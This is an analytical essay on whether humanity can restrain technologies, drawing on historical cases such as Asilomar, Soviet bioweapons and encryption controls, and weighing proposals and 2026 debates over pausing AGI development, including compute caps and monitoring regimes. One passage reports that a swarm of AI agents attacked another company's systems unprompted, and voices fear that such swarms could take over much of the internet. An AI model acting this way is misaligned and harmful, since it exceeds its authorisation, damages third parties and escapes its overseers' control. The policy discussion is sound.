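In July 1974 leading molecular biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until the risks were better understood. Researchers complied, and at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. The method is now routine, and people with diabetes inject insulin made with it. The moratorium held for about seven months among a small group of scientists who knew one another and expected to resume their experiments, so it is weak evidence about whether they would have accepted a permanent ban.

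The Soviet biological weapons programme shows the risk of relying on promises that nobody can check. The United States renounced such weapons in 1969, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned them internationally but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the programme existed until 1992. In the earlier calculation, this case corresponds to a *q* close to zero.

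American controls on encryption failed for a different reason. Officials were trying to stop people from copying software, which is much harder than stopping a large construction project. In the early 1990s the government classified strong encryption as a munition, restricted its export and promoted the Clipper chip, which would have given officials a way to read messages. Barnett and colleagues write that these efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. Five years is a little too short, because the government did not relax most of its export rules until 2000, but they are right that the efforts failed. Encryption already existed, anyone could copy it at almost no cost, and businesses wanted it for online payments.

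Mirror life is not yet evidence either way. The term covers organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses. In December 2024 a group of 38 scientists, some of whom had been working toward mirror cells themselves, warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and urged that nobody make them. The group thought building a mirror cell would take at least another decade, so the technology fails the test of feasibility. The conditions for restraint are unusually good, though, because rivals would share the danger, as in the right-hand column of the table, and chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living mirror cell.

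### Does restraint work only when little is at stake?

Barnett and colleagues respond to most of these cases. They say that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and dams do the same job for nearly the same price, and that cloning would need decades, or even centuries, to give a country a meaningful advantage. They think the fair test is a technology with no substitute and a quick, overwhelming benefit, and they expect every attempt to prevent such a technology to fail.

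The record fits this rule fairly well. No technology that went unbuilt would have given one company or state a large, fast gain that it could keep for itself. But very few technologies have offered such a gain, so the evidence for the rule comes mostly from nuclear weapons, which the United States first built in the middle of a world war. That one case can't show much about what is possible in other circumstances.

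Drago's complaint that the Mechanize view is unfalsifiable applies to this rule too, since defenders can call any technology that people gave up "not decisive" after the fact. To avoid this, they would have to say beforehand which technologies are decisive, as they have done with AI. Drago adds that people can create substitutes, as they did for coal. He proposes AI systems that help workers without replacing them. These probably could not match full automation, but a substitute only has to be good enough to make restraint bearable.

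In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit argues that Mechanize overlooks a change in humanity itself. Humanity coordinates poorly now, but he thinks it is becoming more capable of acting on purpose, and a civilisation that could do so would be able to choose which technologies to build. This is speculative, and the Soviet case shows that a state can sign an agreement without cooperating. Still, Kulveit identifies an assumption in the argument from competition, which is that rivals will remain unable to make a deal.

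Maas adds that impressions of the record can mislead, because people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties but overlook proposals that nobody built. They also tend to assume that an abandoned project would never have worked. He concedes that this was sometimes true, and that it can be hard to establish why a government stopped. But in a few cases, treaties, public pressure or fear of the risks seem to have stopped the projects.

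### What this means for AGI

Many companies and governments expect AGI to bring large gains quickly, which puts it among the hardest technologies to restrain. Maas points out that governments found it easier to drop projects that took a long time to assemble, earned nothing along the way and belonged to a single institution. Many institutions are involved in developing AGI, and AI companies sell each intermediate model.

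The speed of the gain is less certain than its size. Ding and Dafoe argue in *Engines of power* that general-purpose technologies such as electricity affect military strength broadly but with a delay, because they work by raising productivity across the economy. If AI follows this pattern, a state could hold back for a few years and lose less than it fears. But AGI might shorten the delay by doing the research and reorganisation that took people decades, and whether or not it does, rivals will act on the advantage they expect.

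Scarce hardware makes restraint easier. Training the strongest models takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres that use a great deal of power. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) calls smarter-than-human AGI "far from inevitable" and proposes legal caps on the computing power used to train and run AI. Only a handful of companies make the chips, so he thinks governments could enforce the caps through the supply chain and security features in the chips. This would make AGI more like a reactor than like encryption software, at least until someone finishes training it and the model is a file that people can copy.

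AI Impacts notes that the comparison with reactors has limits. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear power station early in its construction, but a data centre that trains a dangerous model may look much like one that updates a search engine. The risk from reactors also grows roughly in proportion to their number, whereas a single very powerful AI system might endanger everyone. If so, as much restraint as the world has shown with nuclear power would not be enough.

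### A proposed agreement

The most detailed plan for collective restraint comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues want the coalition to stop progress before AGI can automate AI research, and to last until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the two countries without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years.

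The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit. Governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. States that refused to join would face export controls and then sanctions. If those failed, the coalition could go further to disrupt a project.

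The plan also restricts research, because better algorithms let people do more with the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would fall below the ceiling in about two years and below the monitoring threshold in a little over six. Sixteen H100s, each running at a realistic 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about two years for a training run of 10²⁴ operations. After two more years of algorithmic progress, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 80 days. To prevent such progress, officials would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this oversight is manageable because only thousands, or tens of thousands, of people have the necessary skills.

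Such monitoring has drawbacks, and they acknowledge that governments could abuse it. They argue that a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny, since it could leave a few people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. This argument will persuade only readers who already expect superintelligence fairly soon.

Scher and colleagues admit that the proposed agreement "would not be robust" to new approaches to AI that need far less computation than today's. Sudden improvements within current methods are also a danger. The transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, and another such advance might come with little warning. If AI could do much of the research, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would be more intrusive. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that the agreement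 would probably work if governments adopted it soon, but wrote that the political will did not exist. They suggested starting with transparency and confidence-building measures that could grow into the full agreement.

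## What does the claim that AGI is inevitable do in the debate over pausing AI?

In 2019 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, paraphrased Oppenheimer when he told the New York Times that "technology happens because it is possible". Taken literally, the remark leaves out everyone who does the work or pays for it, including Microsoft, which invested a billion dollars in OpenAI that year. Yet people draw practical conclusions from the slogan, above all about whether anyone could pause AI.

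### In the Senate and in two essays

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped short passages by theme, looking for beliefs that industry witnesses put forward and senators took up. The three beliefs were that AI is inevitable, that its benefits will be enormous, and that American companies must build it to protect American values.

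William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle", since the algorithms are public and anyone can send software across the world. This is true of existing models, but nobody can copy a model before it is trained, and Nvidia sells the chips that training requires. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers around.

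Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to rule out slowing AI by law. Leach's method can identify a recurring theme, but it can't establish that the theme changed a senator's mind. The quotation supports a weaker claim, because Blumenthal was predicting what people would do, and his reference to a gold rush sounds like a complaint about missing laws. In September 2023, he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to have a licence, so he backed a different limit even though he doubted that a pause would happen.

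Leach also points out that industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable but warned that strict rules would stall it. They could reconcile the two claims by saying that rules in one country would only move the work to another. But then their worry is about who builds AI, which the rules would affect.

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) finds the same belief in two essays from autumn 2024: Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, then presents the Intelligence Age as next. He reduces decades of disputed research and heavy spending to the words "deep learning worked". Barkett argues that this wording makes the decisions of a few companies look like the course of history, and that leaving out competitors and revenue makes the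 companies look like its natural stewards.

The reading of Altman is persuasive, although he also wrote that "human will" paves the path to the Intelligence Age, which fits poorly with the idea that it is bound to happen. The case against Amodei is weaker. Barkett relies on a passage about where humanity "was already headed", but Amodei was writing there about democracy and the rule of law, and he hedged the claim. He wrote more plainly near the start of *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable (unless the risks derail everything)" because market forces drive it. He concluded that he should talk mostly about the risks, since people can still change those.

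### What follows if AGI is coming anyway

Amodei's is one of several conclusions that people draw from the same premise. Others are that governments should not regulate AI, that we should build AGI before a rival does, and that society should prepare for it. Each conclusion needs at least one further premise.

Anyone who argues against regulation because AGI is inevitable also has to assume that rules cannot improve how it arrives, and inevitability does not imply that. Even if people were certain to invent cars, they could still choose whether to require seat belts.

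The argument for building AGI first assumes that the winner would gain a lasting advantage and use it better than the loser would. It also assumes that hurrying would not cause a disaster that ruins both.

A company that tries to build AGI more safely than its rivals helps on balance only if its good influence on them outweighs how much it speeds them up. Amodei calls his version of this strategy a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in that practice. He grants that a company at the front also accelerates the field, and his examples of good influence don't show which effect is larger.

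Preparing for AGI requires the weakest assumptions, since it makes sense if AGI is fairly likely and preparation would help. But preparation doesn't replace delay, because a delay gives people more time to prepare. Altman told the Senate that his company could either give institutions time to adjust or build a very powerful system in secret and release it all at once. Leach observes that Altman did not offer the option of not building the system.

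Most of these conclusions would follow just as well if AGI were only very likely. Someone who thinks AGI is very likely has nearly as much reason to prepare for it, or to try to build it first, as someone who thinks it is certain. The claim that AGI is inevitable matters mainly to the argument that limits are futile.

### Does the claim make itself true?

Critics such as Fisher and Severini say that belief in inevitability helps to bring AGI about. Investors who expect AGI fund the companies most likely to build it, and rivals who fear falling behind spend more. People who would have supported a limit decide that the cause is hopeless. Politicians then hear little demand for a limit, and the lack of one looks like proof that nobody could have imposed it.

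Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, similarly accuses Altman and Amodei of talking as though they were "passive witnesses to an inevitable danger" that someone else should prevent.

The early steps are plausible, since a company has to persuade investors before it can build an expensive data centre. It is harder to show that opposition then fades. Barkett studied how the essays work as texts and left their effect on readers to future research, and Leach did not survey the public. A researcher could test the effect by telling a random half of a sample that AGI is inevitable, then asking everyone whether they support limits. The message might discourage people or frighten them into demanding action. Opposition has not disappeared. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said in November 2026 that the US midterm elections had shown how strongly voters feel about AI, and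 that politicians in Washington could now discuss a pause openly.

A forecast can also be both self-serving and correct. To show that the claim makes itself true, critics would have to show that AGI would not arrive, or would arrive much later, if fewer people believed in it. Defenders can answer that AGI's potential value is enough to draw people to build it, even if nobody calls it inevitable. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the Senate that AGI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion, "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". But that value attracts only people who expect to be able to obtain it, so the attraction also depends on belief. Russell evidently did not think it irresistible, since he had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

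### Amodei's change of course in 2026

In his 2026 essays, Amodei's position on slowing AI changed considerably, but he continued to reject a pause. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, he called the belief that doom is inevitable false and "self-fulfilling", but he also called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He thought the creation of AI had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor. He argued that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and that if every democracy held back, authoritarian countries would continue because nobody could enforce an agreement.

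Pessimism about agreements can be self-fulfilling if pessimism about doom can. In his January essay, Amodei left some room for choice. He wanted democracies to deny autocracies advanced chips and use the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Amodei was committing himself to a race because he expected others to go ahead regardless.

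In July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. More than 1,100 people signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The AI Daily Brief. The letter warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace". In January Amodei had given the lack of enforcement as a reason slowing down could not work, but the signatories treated a similar lack as a problem people could solve.

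By September Amodei was calling for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, and progress had sped up sharply since about the summer. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over much of the internet.

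He also explained why he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023. The models were too weak to show the dangerous behaviour that needed study, so researchers would not have known what to do with the time. He compared studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

These are mostly reasons for wanting a slowdown. Nothing about the transistor or the rivalry with China had changed since January. To make a slowdown workable, Amodei proposed that each company give outside evaluators employee-like access so they could check whether it kept its promises. Companies in democracies would then coordinate with government help, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian governments where possible. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whether or not its rivals did.

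In Part 2, at the end of November, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. All three bear on whether a pause is desirable, but only the first has much to do with whether it is feasible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible, so he evidently believes that at least one company could stop. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

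### What one company's delay achieves

By then, Anthropic had itself delayed pretraining its next model, according to a passage from Amodei that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei says the company put off pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei called the delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

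Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that in the group's forecasting model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. The group thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small partly because Anthropic continues its research during the delay and can use what its staff learn in the postponed AI model. Other companies also keep training their models.

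This fits the argument that a single company which holds back changes little. But the estimate concerns one delayed training run, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if every leading company stopped both training and research. Other measures are more effective in the same model. Amodei proposed a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. If such a rule began in January 2027 and covered even small improvements, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. If this continued as AI progress accelerates, Lifland expects delays of about two and four weeks, respectively. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

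Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the offer of an agreement is serious. If China kept racing anyway, he would have development resume, but as slowly as possible without losing the race.

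Supporters of a global pause disagree about whether a company should stop alone. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA* ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), opposes companies stopping unilaterally with no plan for what happens if the race continues. If a global pause fails, Alexander would rather have the companies most concerned about safety in front, so that they can use their lead for alignment research at the last moment. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that a company can stop, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody else stops. This would limit what the company loses by stopping alone. But Irving admits that this is difficult too, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

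In 1977 Winner remarked that a slowdown of research was unthinkable. If he meant this literally, it was too strong, because molecular biologists had paused some of their research a few years earlier. If he meant that powerful people would not consider a slowdown, the remark no longer holds for AI. The head of a leading company has called for one, and opponents of a slowdown have to argue against it on its merits.

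### The case against slowing down

President Trump is among those critics. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he resisted the September calls for a slowdown and attacked Anthropic. According to Axios, his adviser David Sacks described the November proposals as "regulatory capture", in which an industry obtains rules that serve its own interests. The suspicion is reasonable, because a rich company can afford audits and resident evaluators more easily than a newcomer can, and a slowdown might preserve the leading company's advantage. But Sacks's charge makes sense only if the rules would have an effect, so it is a reason to design them carefully or to reject them, and does not show that AI is beyond control.

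The objection about China is more serious. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a longer American pause could give up that lead. This is a strong argument against the United States stopping alone for years, though Barrett calls it a canard. It is weaker against an agreement that includes China. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, the Center for American Progress urged both governments to discuss slowing AI at their talks in September, and the White House then took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is much less than a pause, but it shows that the two governments can agree on something.

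Hendrycks and Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, argued about enforcement at a New York Times conference in November. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He would exempt narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and let companies keep selling access to their existing models. He said he had once preferred narrower rules, but the companies had blocked them for years. Hodak answered that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

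Hodak's answer concerns the surveillance a pause would require, not whether a pause is possible. If that surveillance is unacceptable, people should reject the pause, but that would be their decision. How much surveillance is needed depends on what the pause covers. Governments could watch a small number of huge data centres without watching everybody, though Hodak's warning will apply more if better algorithms make it necessary to adopt the wider monitoring that Scher and colleagues propose.

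Some opponents of a pause don't think AGI is inevitable, and they worry that a pause could stop progress for longer than intended. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that AI progress depends on cheaper computing and rising investment. It says that investment depends on momentum and market sentiment, so a pause would probably cause a long slump that would be hard to reverse. Wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction, and concludes that people should go ahead while they can.

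Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the opposite. She considers it far more important to stop dangerous AI soon than to avoid stopping it too much, partly because a society that gave up something so valuable would probably return to it. She writes that "Forever is a long time". Here the person who wants to stop AI is the more confident that it would come back. Wolajacy's own account partly supports her, because cheaper computing would keep lowering the cost of starting again. That cost might fall slowly, though, since demand for AI now pays for much of the progress in chips.
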